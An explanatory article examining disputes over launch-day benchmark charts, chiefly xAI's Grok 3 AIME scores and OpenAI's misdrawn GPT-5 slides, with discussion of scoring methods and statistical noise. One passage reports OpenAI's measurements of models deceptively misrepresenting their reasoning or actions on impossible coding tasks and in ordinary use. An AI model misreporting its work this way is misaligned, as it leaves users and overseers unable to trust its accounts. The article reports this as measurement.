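# Disputes over AI labs' launch-day benchmark charts, from Grok 3 to GPT-5 and after

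## What the bars on a launch chart measure

AI companies usually release a new model with a launch chart, a graph that compares the model's test scores with those of older and rival models. Competitors and outside researchers often dispute the chart within hours. Two such disputes in 2025 concerned the mathematics scores that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published for Grok 3 in February, and the incorrectly drawn bars that OpenAI showed at the launch of GPT-5 in August.

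A launch chart is partly a technical result and partly an advertisement. The lab that built the model normally runs the tests, decides which results to show, picks the baselines (the rival or older scores used for comparison) and draws the graph. OpenAI's launch page for o3-mini (2025), a small model built for step-by-step reasoning, credits sixteen people under the heading "Eval", all from the company's own list of authors. The page has charts for mathematics, science and programming, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. Each bar shows a single score, which depends heavily on how many attempts the model had at each question and how long it reasoned.

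### The exam

The Grok 3 dispute was about scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME. The Mathematical Association of America sets two papers a year for school students who did very well in an earlier contest, and each student may sit only one. Each paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. People who test AI models generally use both papers, so each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points. The median human score is between 4 and 6 out of 15, according to *AIME Benchmark*, a page by the independent testing company Vals AI.

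The format suits automatic grading because a program can mark a whole number without judging the working, and a blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand. But the questions and answers go online soon after the exam, so a later model may have been trained on them. Vals AI found it suspicious that models did better on the 2024 exam papers than on the 2025 ones.

MathArena, a public testing project from ETH Zurich, exists mainly to get around this problem. Its team runs models on new competitions as close to the exam date as possible and flags any model released afterwards. *MathArena* (2025) reports that the team uses the settings each model's maker recommends, gives every model the same prompt, and averages the results of four answers to each question. On AIME 2024, most models scored 10 to 20 points above what human results on the 2024 and 2025 exams would predict, which the team reads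 as a sign of contamination. The team also found that eight of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, mostly the easier ones, were already online in similar form.

In early 2025, AIME could still distinguish the best models, but it has since become too easy to rank them. Epoch AI's page on *Grok-3 mini* lists a top score of 100% on a mock version of the exam.

### One attempt, any attempt, and the vote

A language model generates its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Labs can turn those answers into one score in several ways.

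- **pass@1** is the share of questions the model gets right with one attempt each. Testers usually run the exam several times and average, which makes the figure steadier but does not give the model any extra help.
- **pass@k** is the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is right.
- **cons@64**, short for consensus, is the score when the model answers each question 64 times and the tester marks only its most common answer.

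The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021). The method samples n answers to a question, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number of correct ones, c. The estimate for that question is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include no correct one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 answers are right, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94.

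Even specialists mix up these labels. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, carries a correction because it had used "pass@" for what was really a vote. The difference matters in practice because, to benefit from pass@64 on a mathematics exam, someone would have to know which of the 64 answers was right. This is less of a problem in programming, where one can run the code to check it. Anyone willing to pay for 64 answers can take a vote among them without an answer key.

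A hypothetical test of ten questions shows the effect of the vote. Suppose the model always gets five of them right. On each of another three, it is right 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up often. On each of the last two, it is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time.

| Questions | Expected marks, pass@1 | Expected marks, cons@64 | Expected marks, pass@64 |
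|---|---|---|---|
| Five it always gets right | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Three at 40%, errors scattered | 1.2 | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |
| Two at 30%, with a 50% trap | 0.6 | about 0.1 | about 2.0 |
| Score | 68% | about 80% | about 100% |

On the three scattered questions, the right answer gets about 26 of the 64 votes and no wrong answer gets nearly as many, so majority voting marks all three correct. On the two trap questions, the right answer gets about 19 votes and the trap answer about 32. The right answer wins such a vote only about 3% of the time, so both questions are marked wrong. The model is the same in both columns, and the difference in score comes from the voting.

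Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch page for o1, reports AIME 2024 scores of 74.4% for pass@1 and 83.3% for cons@64, with the cons@64 gain shown as a shaded extension of the bar. o1 reached 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, cons@64 raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and it slightly lowered the score on the biology questions. A nine-point gain on one test is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) states that Grok 3's 93.3% on AIME 2025 was also a cons@64 score.

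Voting can also raise a model's average score while making a correct result less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting made a correct result less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Yet both averages rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a minority of questions gained a great deal. I would not apply those percentages to AIME, because the models were far weaker than any on a 2025 launch chart, and wrong answers coincide more easily among GPQA's four options than among AIME's thousand possible answers.

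### Effort inside a single attempt

Voting and longer reasoning are two ways to raise a score with test-time compute, the computing a model does while answering rather than during training. Longer reasoning does this in a single attempt. OpenAI sold o3-mini with three levels of reasoning effort (low, medium and high), which control how long the model works before it answers. *Reasoning in High Gear*, a news item on the release, explains that higher levels use more reasoning tokens, the fragments of text in which a model does its working, and so take more time and money. OpenAI has not disclosed how many tokens each level uses.

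*MathArena* has the results for AIME 2025, all of them pass@1. The costs are averages for one run through one competition.

| Model and effort | AIME 2025 score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 48.3% | $0.34 |
| o3-mini, medium | 76.7% | $0.92 |
| o3-mini, high | 86.7% | $1.92 |
| o1, medium | 81.7% | $24.06 |

The effort setting alone changed o3-mini's score by 38 points, about four times what the vote added to o1's score on the previous year's exam. o1 at medium effort cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini at high effort and scored somewhat lower. A chart on which every bar is pass@1 therefore gives each model the same number of attempts but may still compare very unequal amounts of computing. A like-for-like comparison needs the same scoring method and questions for every model, along with published settings so that readers can see how much computing each score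 took.

### How much thirty questions can show

Even if the method is the same for every bar, luck affects the scores, because 30 questions is a small sample. The *MathArena* paper treats each answer as a weighted coin toss that comes up right with probability p. The variance of a score on N questions is then p(1−p)/N, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate. For o3-mini at high effort, p is 0.867. With N = 30, the variance is 0.867 × 0.133 / 30, or about 0.0038, and the standard error is about 6 points. The usual 95% interval extends nearly twice that far on each side, from roughly 75% to 99%.

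The model's score on these 30 questions is on record, but the examiners could have set different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the questions as a draw from a much larger pool. The standard error estimates how much the score would change with another draw. Anyone who wants to call a model better at mathematics has to account for that part of the error, though someone who cares only about this year's exam can ignore it.

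Readers use launch charts to compare models, so the error that matters most is the error of the gap between two bars. If two models took different tests, the errors in their scores would compound, and one test might simply be easier. When both answer the same questions, much of this error cancels, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Suppose two models score 26 and 24 out of 30, and their results differ on only two questions, both solved only by the stronger model. The formula for separate tests gives the gap a standard error of 9.6 percentage points. Miller recommends using the question-by-question differences, which gives 4.6. The 6.7-point gap is still weak evidence, because if each model were equally likely to win each of those two questions, the stronger one would win both a quarter of the time.

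That example understates the noise, since real models disagree more often. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two models is about as large as that of a single model's score when each question is attempted once. For strong models on AIME, that is about 6 points. A lead would need to be about 12 points, or nearly four questions, to pass the conventional 95% test.

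Running the exam several times averages out the luck in which answer the model happens to give, but not the luck in which questions the examiners happened to set. Lemmata (2025), a blog that went through the first 2025 paper question by question using MathArena's data, illustrates the difference. At high effort, o3-mini got problem 5 right three times out of four, so more runs would give a more precise estimate of its success rate on that problem. It failed problems 14 and 15 on all four tries. A fifth failure on problem 15 would be almost no evidence of how the model would have done on a different final question.

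The benefit of averaging over repeated answers depends on how much of the variance in a score comes from the answers and how much from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. Repeated answers can help more in measuring the gap between two models, because comparing them on the same questions already cancels much of the variance from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that averaging cuts the smallest detectable gap from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

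MathArena reports a score of 86.7% for o3-mini at high effort, plus or minus 6.1 points at 95% confidence. That margin is too narrow as a measure of uncertainty about the model's skill. The paper defines N as the number of questions, which is 30, but its formula gives 6.1 when N is 120, the total number of answers from four runs. Miller warns against pooling answers this way because four answers to one question are not independent evidence. The right margin is between 6 and 12 points, and closer to 12 the more consistently the model passes or fails the same questions.

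Small differences in set-up add error that none of these formulas cover. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) averaged 64 runs per question on four openly available models. When they repeated an AIME test with nothing changed, scores moved by at most 1.4 points. When they used another transcription of the same exam that handled the diagrams differently, scores moved by as much as 3.9 points, more than one question is worth.

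## Was the Grok 3 chart misleading? OpenAI's charge and xAI's defence

xAI introduced Grok 3 on Monday 17 February 2025 in a livestream that Elon Musk hosted. The Grok account on X called it the "world's smartest AI", and Wccftech's *xAI claims Grok 3 is the world's smartest AI* (2025) noted that some experts already saw problems in the benchmarks. On the AIME 2025 chart, the bars for the two Grok models had a light blue segment on top, and some viewers could only guess what it meant. On 18 February an X user called "wh" wrote that if the light part was a "best of N" score, Grok 3 was really about as good as OpenAI's o1, which would put xAI about nine months behind. LatestLY (2025), a news site, reproduced this post and the main ones that followed.

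xAI published its written announcement on 19 February. The text attributes Grok 3's 93.3% to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", so the top of the bar was a vote over 64 answers. On 20 February Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of cheating. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that this was "completely wrong". Teortaxes, a pseudonymous X user and declared fan of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, argued the same day that OpenAI's own score deserved more scrutiny.

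### Two scores for Grok, one for o3-mini

The dispute was about a missing score. xAI's chart showed two AIME 2025 scores for each of its own models but only one for o3-mini at high effort, OpenAI's best available model on this test.

| Model | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | about 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.7% | not on the chart |

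Data Phoenix, an AI news site, attributes the Grok figures to xAI and the o3-mini figure to MathArena, which scores single attempts without voting. Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) later gave the same pass@1 score for Grok 3, 77.3%. Google's table also lists 93.3% for multiple attempts. Google says it generally used the scores that rivals reported for their own models, so its table confirms what xAI reported but is not an independent test of Grok 3.

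The tops of the bars put Grok 3 first, Grok 3 mini second and o3-mini third, but the order reverses if every model gets one attempt. Grok 3's top score of 93.3% is 28 questions out of 30, o3-mini's 86.7% is 26, and the full Grok 3's one-attempt score of 77.3% is a little over 23. xAI's lead was therefore two questions, and o3-mini's lead over the full Grok 3 with one attempt each was about three. Both gaps are smaller than the 12 points or so needed for good evidence of a difference in skill beyond this exam.

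xAI's method is also not fully clear. Grok 3 mini's 90.8% does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 30, which a single vote on each question would normally produce. xAI may have averaged several votes or split the credit for ties.

### Did o3-mini win "every eval"?

Power called it disappointing that xAI's staff had reasons to "cheat and deceive in evals", and wrote that o3-mini was "better in every eval compared to grok 3". In the same post, Power called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model" that xAI had no need to oversell.

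There is a good case for the first part of this. People read a bar chart by comparing heights, and the Grok bars reached their full height only because each model had answered every question 64 times. The difference would also matter to customers. OpenAI let all its paying users select o3-mini at high effort, so 86.7% was the score of a setting they could use. xAI told subscribers to press a "Think" button, and nothing in its announcement suggests that this button generated 64 answers and took a vote. xAI had also mentioned a "Big Brain" mode with extra computing, but the day after the livestream "wh" was still asking how it differed from "Think".

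The claim about "every eval" is easier to check. The table below compares Grok 3's scores with the single-attempt scores for o3-mini at high effort.

| Test | Grok 3, one attempt | Grok 3, vote of 64 | o3-mini (high), one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 83.9% | 93.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.2% | 84.6% | 77.0% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 76.0% | 78.0% | cannot take images |

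*Qwen3 Technical Report* gives Grok 3's single-attempt score on AIME 2024, and R&D World gives its majority-vote score. The other Grok scores are in Google's table, and the o3-mini scores come from MathArena and OpenAI.

Power was right about both years of AIME but not about GPQA, where Grok 3 was slightly ahead with one attempt. Its three-point lead is well within the noise on a 198-question test, and *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives o3-mini 80% on GPQA, which would make the two models equal but still not put o3-mini ahead. Voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 points on AIME 2025 but by only about four on GPQA and two on MMMU, so the choice of method mattered most on the disputed chart.

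Grok 3 mini's results are stronger evidence against Power's claim. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the model in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Fast Company Middle East gives o3-mini's LiveCodeBench score as 74.1%. These were still xAI's results. When Epoch AI tested a June 2025 version of Grok 3 mini, it scored 76% on GPQA, about the same as o3-mini. On single-attempt scores, then, o3-mini seems to have been ahead on the newest mathematics exam, and the models were close elsewhere.

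The comparison could be unequal without xAI having deceived anyone. The chart distinguished the two scores by colour, which let other people recover the 77.3%. xAI had also named the method in writing a day before Power's post, which counts against an attempt to hide it. But that disclosure was incomplete, because the announcement attaches the label cons@64 only to the AIME 2025 score. The next sentence gives 84.6% on GPQA with no label, although Google's table shows that this score also came from a vote among 64 answers. xAI then praises Grok 3 mini for "cost-efficient reasoning" and cites its 95.8% on AIME 2024, again without naming a method. That score was probably a vote as well, and if it took 64 answers per question, it is weak evidence of low cost.

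The guess by "wh" was roughly right about Grok 3's level. MathArena measured o1 at 81.7% on AIME 2025, a little above Grok 3's single-attempt score. On AIME 2024 and GPQA, Grok 3's single-attempt scores were higher than OpenAI's published scores for o1. The nine-month estimate is harder to justify, because OpenAI had announced o1 only five months earlier.

### "The same method you guys used"

Babuschkin replied that xAI "just used the same method you guys used", and included a chart of AIME 2024 scores. OpenAI had drawn its bars this way first. Its o1 announcement in September 2024 used a solid bar for pass@1 and a shaded extension for a majority vote over 64 samples. Interconnects called the meaning of the shading "a common missed detail" in December 2024. From xAI's side, OpenAI staff were attacking a rival for a style of chart that their own company had made familiar. xAI had shown both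 scores for its own models, and had taken the o3-mini score from a public source that gave no majority-vote score.

What matters is which models got the extra attempts. OpenAI's o1 announcement has a table with both scores for every model on AIME 2024.

| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. xAI's chart allowed only a pass@1 comparison with o3-mini, in which both Grok models scored lower.

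The o3-mini launch chart of January 2025 is closer to what xAI did, because only some of its bars had shading. But OpenAI gave the advantage to the older models. Its announcement says that "gray shaded regions" show the vote of 64, and its text description of the chart says that the older models are grey and the newer ones yellow, so the shading seems to belong to the o1 family. Data Phoenix also thinks OpenAI was showing that o3-mini with one attempt could beat o1 with 64.

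On AIME 2024, o3-mini at high effort scored higher with one attempt than o1 did with a vote, but the size of the gap is uncertain. o1 scored 83.3% with a vote. The text description gives o3-mini 83.6%, while a later OpenAI chart gives it 87.3%. *Reasoning in High Gear* reported at the time of the launch that o3-mini beat o1 by 1 to 4 points across several tests, which fits the 87.3% figure much better. The later chart is headed "with tools" and has an asterisk beside o3-mini, but o3-mini probably had no tools in OpenAI's test, because its 86.5% on AIME 2025 in that chart almost matches the 86.7% that MathArena measured without tools.

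Babuschkin was therefore right that OpenAI had drawn its charts in a similar way, but wrong to treat the comparisons as equivalent. OpenAI showed majority-vote scores either for every model or for the baseline. xAI showed them for its new models but not for the strongest baseline, and this omission changed which model ranked first.

### How much computing goes into one attempt

Two other critics thought the argument over voting missed a larger problem. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, asked the morning after the livestream what the shaded regions showed. His main complaint, in *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, was that without exact details nobody could know the inference cost (the cost of producing the answers) for any model on the chart. He also pointed out that xAI had shown only four language-model evaluations, while DeepSeek and Google launched comparable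 models with 10 to 20, and that OpenAI's o3, announced but not yet released, had clearly higher scores. He still counted Grok 3 among the best models available.

Teortaxes had plotted the models' cons@64 scores and thought that Grok "looks good there". The post objected instead to OpenAI's "TTC chicanery" (TTC is test-time compute) behind the single-attempt score of "o3-mini-*high*". On this view, pass@1 makes an unequal comparison look equal because it ignores the effort setting. That setting made a 38-point difference to o3-mini's score on AIME 2025, more than twice what voting added to Grok 3's score.

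OpenAI did not publish how many tokens each effort level uses, but MathArena's costs allow an estimate. *Reasoning in High Gear* gives a price of $4.40 per million output tokens. MathArena paid an average of $1.92 to run o3-mini once through a competition at high effort, which buys about 436,000 tokens, or roughly 14,500 for each of 30 questions. The same calculation gives about 7,000 tokens per question at medium effort and 2,600 at low. By this estimate, o3-mini uses a little over twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium, and between five and six times as many as at low.

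This partly supports Teortaxes, but a vote of 64 multiplies the computing by 64, far more than the effort setting does. The setting also appeared in the model's name on the chart, and any developer with access to o3-mini could measure its cost. Nobody outside xAI could do the same for Grok 3 in February, because the company had not yet opened it to developers. The complaint about undisclosed computing is a fair criticism of both companies' charts, but at the time it applied more strongly to xAI's.

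### What independent tests found

The best independent evidence concerns the smaller model, Grok 3 Mini. *MathArena* tested it at high effort after xAI had made it available to developers, using the same procedure as for o3-mini. On AIME 2025, Grok 3 Mini scored 81.7%, close to the roughly 82% on xAI's own chart, while o3-mini scored 86.7%. On the February 2025 HMMT, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, Grok 3 Mini scored 74.2% and o3-mini 67.5%.

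AIME and HMMT have 30 questions each. Over all 60, Grok 3 Mini averaged 77.9% and o3-mini 77.1%, a difference of about half a question. MathArena's ranges for the two models overlap on both contests. OpenAI's model would lead on a chart of AIME alone and xAI's on a chart of HMMT alone, but neither chart would be good evidence that one model was better at mathematics.

Grok 3 Mini was much cheaper, averaging $0.32 per run against $1.92 for o3-mini at high effort. At low effort the price gap was narrower, $0.11 against $0.34, but Grok 3 Mini also scored much higher on AIME 2025, with 65.0% against o3-mini's 48.3%. xAI's claim about cost-efficient reasoning therefore has independent support, although the voted scores in its announcement were a poor way to show it. The prices also complicate the idea of a fair comparison, because one run of o3-mini at high effort costs as much as six runs of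 Grok 3 Mini. Someone with a fixed budget could reasonably compare o3-mini's single answer with a vote of six from Grok 3 Mini, but not with a vote of 64, which would cost about ten times as much.

These results have two limits. MathArena tested a version of Grok 3 Mini that came out after both contests, so its training data could have included the questions, whereas OpenAI released o3-mini before either contest. MathArena's AIME and HMMT results also leave out the full Grok 3, whose 93.3% score started the dispute. The full model appears only in the results for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs. It scored 2.0 points out of 42 there and o3-mini scored 0.9, but MathArena could not statistically separate the bottom seven of the ten models, which included both.

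### The price of the missing bar

xAI could have avoided most of this dispute cheaply. At MathArena's average of $1.92 per run, 64 runs of o3-mini at high effort come to about $123. The job would have needed 1,920 requests and about 28 million tokens. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that even the lowest tier of developers with access could send 5,000 requests and 4 million tokens a minute, so the limits would have added only minutes. xAI had five days between the release of the second AIME paper on 12 February and the livestream. OpenAI's staff could have produced the number just as easily when they complained about its absence.

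Including the missing bar might not have hurt xAI. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) records that o3-mini at high effort failed the last two questions of the first paper on all four of MathArena's tries. If voting corrected neither answer, its highest possible score would be 28 out of 30, the same as Grok 3 got with voting. A chart with cons@64 scores for both models would then have shown Grok 3 level with o3-mini or slightly ahead. Four tries are too few to be sure. A model that finds the right answer 10% of the time will miss it four times in a row about two times in three, and that answer could still win a vote of 64 if the wrong answers were scattered widely enough.

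## The GPT-5 charts: careless error or misleading marketing?

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a livestream in which the bars on two slides did not match their labels. Viewers could spot the mistake without knowing anything about how labs test models. xAI had drawn its Grok 3 bars correctly, but faced a complaint about an unequal baseline.

### Wrong bars and a wrong number

About five minutes into the broadcast, OpenAI showed its results on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model gets the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects and a description of a problem, and must change the code to fix it. The tester then runs tests on the result. Kellogg recorded the slide's labels in *they corrected this already*, a Bluesky thread from launch day. GPT-5 scored 74.9% with thinking (step-by-step reasoning before it answers) and 52.8% without. OpenAI's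 previous reasoning model, o3, scored 69.1%, and the older GPT-4o scored 30.8%. GPT-5's two scores shared one bar, with the gain from thinking stacked on top.

The o3 bar was far too short. FlowingData, a data visualisation site, pointed out that it was the same height as GPT-4o's, although o3 scored more than twice as high. GPT-5's 52.8% segment was nearly twice as tall as o3's bar, according to *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* (Landymore, 2025). Since 52.8% is 1.7 times GPT-4o's 30.8%, a single mistake could explain the whole slide. Somebody may have given o3 a bar of GPT-4o's height and drawn the other bars correctly.

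On a correct chart, o3's bar would be 92% as tall as GPT-5's. If only o3's bar was wrong, it was about 41% as tall on the slide, making GPT-5's 5.8-point lead look like 44 points. The mistake also hid the fact that GPT-5 without thinking had scored 16 points below o3.

The other faulty slide came 25 minutes later and showed rates of "coding deception". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety, defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For the coding test, OpenAI gives the model a task it cannot finish, for example because it has no network access or the job is far too large. The score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's graders class as deceptive, so lower is better. The slide listed 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but PC Gamer noted in *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* that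 o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's.

On this chart, the number was wrong. OpenAI's corrected chart gives GPT-5 a rate of 16.5%, which the system card rounds to 0.17, against 0.47 for o3. Since 16.5 is 35% of 47.4, the bar heights suggest that somebody probably drew GPT-5's bar to the true value and then mislabelled it. This fits what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* quotes him as saying that one slide had accurate numbers and bad bars, and that "on another slide we screwed up numbers". The wrong label made GPT-5's rate look three times as high as it was, so Tech.co is mistaken in saying that the charts made GPT-5 seem better at avoiding deception than it was.

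The corrected rate may still make GPT-5 look slightly better than it is, because OpenAI had trained the model on similar impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, asked whether this amounted to "training on the test". In a large set of conversations that resembled ordinary use, OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. This was a fall of a little over half, compared with about two thirds on the coding test.

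### OpenAI's explanation and the critics' case

Altman called the SWE-bench slide a "mega chart screwup" on X, and the person who runs OpenAI's official account apologised for an "unintentional chart crime". The next day on Reddit, Altman blamed mistakes by exhausted staff who had stayed late to put the livestream together. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that he also said the accompanying blog post and system card were accurate. The system card does have the right deception rate. However, Tech.co and Landymore both report that OpenAI corrected charts in the blog post too, so Altman's description may fit only the corrected version.

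The critics were not much reassured. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, ranked the SWE-bench slide "among the worst chart crimes of the century". It had made a modest improvement look large in a broadcast meant to sell the new model, and nobody had caught the error beforehand, though the labels were right beside the bars. PC Gamer saw this as complacency, and complained that OpenAI had left the original video, bad charts included, on YouTube. The magazine also thought the fixes raised new questions. A note on the corrected SWE-bench chart said that the scores covered only 477 of the 500 problems, and some observers wondered whether OpenAI had left out the inconvenient ones.

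Carelessness is still a better explanation for the drawing errors than intent. The label on the deception slide showed GPT-5 doing worse than o3 where OpenAI was claiming an improvement, a mistake nobody would choose if they were trying to make the model look good. Someone trying to deceive would also have had little reason to print the true SWE-bench scores next to the misdrawn bars. Even PC Gamer thought incompetence was more likely than conspiracy.

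The checking was probably poor all round, since staff missed an error that hurt OpenAI as well as one that favored it. That weakens the subtler suspicion that staff check less carefully when an error pleases them. Charting software that works from a table of figures would not normally produce either error, which suggests that somebody edited the slides by hand. Several writers wondered whether GPT-5 had made the charts, but none offered any evidence.

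None of this helped viewers, who saw a lead over o3 more than seven times its real size. OpenAI's launch figures were still not fully reliable afterwards. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI changed the reported hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% after publication and then back again. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates.

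### The 23 missing problems

The note about 477 problems did apply to GPT-5's 74.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the main launch post, states that all its SWE-bench runs use a fixed subset of 477 tasks that the company had validated on its own infrastructure. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives two slightly different reasons for omitting the other problems. A caption says their solutions "did not reliably pass" on OpenAI's infrastructure, while a footnote says the problems "could not run" there. These solutions are presumably the known correct fixes. If a correct fix fails the tests on a lab's servers, the lab cannot fairly grade a model's attempt at that problem on them.

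The objection spread because a rival model had a nearly identical score. Two days before the GPT-5 launch, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported 74.5% for that model on all 500 problems. In its launch post, OpenAI called 74.9% a new state of the art, a claim that rested on a lead of 0.4 points. On 11 August an X user compared the two scores and asked where the 23 missing problems were, in a post that PC Gamer reproduced. Elon Musk, whose own company had faced criticism over its Grok 3 charts in February, also took an interest.

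OpenAI probably did not choose the 23 omitted problems to help GPT-5 past Anthropic, because it had used the same sentence about 477 tasks when it announced o3-mini on 31 January, six months earlier, and had put "n=477" in the chart's title. Anthropic also knew about the subset, since it noted in its Opus 4.1 post that OpenAI's scores come from 477 problems. The January announcement did not list the omitted problems, so the only evidence that the subset stayed the same is OpenAI's word and the matching count.

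The GPT-5 developer post does list them. Seven of the 23 come from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, four come from the documentation tool Sphinx, and the rest come from six other projects.

Other testers left problems out too. Epoch AI excludes 16 that do not run reliably on its systems, and notes that Anthropic had scored an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 489, though Anthropic later got all 500 working. OpenAI had itself released the benchmark as a "human-validated" set in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), yet a year later it was still leaving out 23 problems. OpenAI also disclosed less on the livestream than it had in January, at least if Kellogg's description of the slide is complete, because the description does not include "n=477". The fairest criticism is that OpenAI claimed a record by comparing its score on part of the test with a rival's score on all of it.

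### How far the score could fall

GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 problems it was tested on, or 74.9%. Its score on the full set of 500 would depend on how many of the other 23 it solved.

| Omitted problems solved | Score on all 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
| 15 (level with Opus 4.1) | 74.5% |
| 17 (about its usual rate) | 74.9% |
| All 23 | 76.1% |

Mowshowitz mentions a critic called Graham who counted all 23 omitted problems as failures, which lowered GPT-5's score to 71.5%, below the 72.7% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4. Mowshowitz rejected the calculation as "maximally uncharitable". The 71.5% figure is a true lower limit, but it would be a sensible estimate only if GPT-5 were likely to fail every omitted problem. OpenAI said it left them out because its servers could not mark them reliably, which is not evidence that they are unusually hard.

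Epoch AI has better evidence on how much such omissions matter. On a leaderboard run by the benchmark's developers, the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 problems, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 that Epoch leaves out, so it apparently solved about ten of the 16, close to its usual rate. Epoch leaves out fewer problems than OpenAI did, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that GPT-5 would have scored near 74.9% on the full set.

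To match Opus 4.1, however, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 missing problems, or 65%, so its lead would disappear if those problems were only somewhat harder than the rest. The lead was not good evidence of a better model anyway, because 0.4 points is two problems out of 500. By Wang's rule of thumb, a convincing lead on a test of this size would be about 4 points. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, still reported that GPT-5 "outperformed" Opus 4.1.

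### The same test under other conditions

The two labs' scores also came from different set-ups. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and told it in a short added prompt to verify its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI disclosed this and said the prompt had not helped o3. Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking and gave it one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

Independent testers ran several models in the same harness. The Epoch AI scores in the table are the ones Mowshowitz reported in August 2025, with GPT-5 at medium effort. The Vals AI scores come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, which used all 500 problems.

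| Tester | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74.9% | 69.1% | not shown | not shown |
| Anthropic | not yet released | not rerun | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Vals AI | 68.8% | 49.8% | not reported | 65.0% |
| Epoch AI | 59% | not reported | 63% | not reported |

Opus 4.1 scored four points higher than GPT-5 in Epoch's test. Mowshowitz guessed that GPT-5 would have reached about 61% at high effort, which would halve the gap and leave it well within the noise. Vals AI ranked GPT-5 first of the 13 models it tested, but its results do not include Opus 4.1. The two tests neither refute OpenAI's claim to the record nor give it much support. OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark and explains why in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

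In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than o3, more than three times the lead on OpenAI's corrected chart. GPT-5's advance over o3 could therefore have been larger than OpenAI's own figures implied, although Vals AI gave every model the same tools and mostly used each provider's default settings, which may have suited o3 badly. Even 19 points is less than half the lead suggested by the bars on OpenAI's faulty slide.

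## Do labs pick the numbers that flatter them? The critics' case and the labs' case

A launch chart can mislead even when its scores are accurate and its bars are drawn correctly, because the lab also chooses which version of the new model to test, which harness to run it in, and how many tools and attempts to give it. Critics say labs make these choices in their own favor. The labs reply that a model's best result is worth knowing, and that they disclose how they got it.

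### Grok 4's tools, extra agents and self-marked proofs

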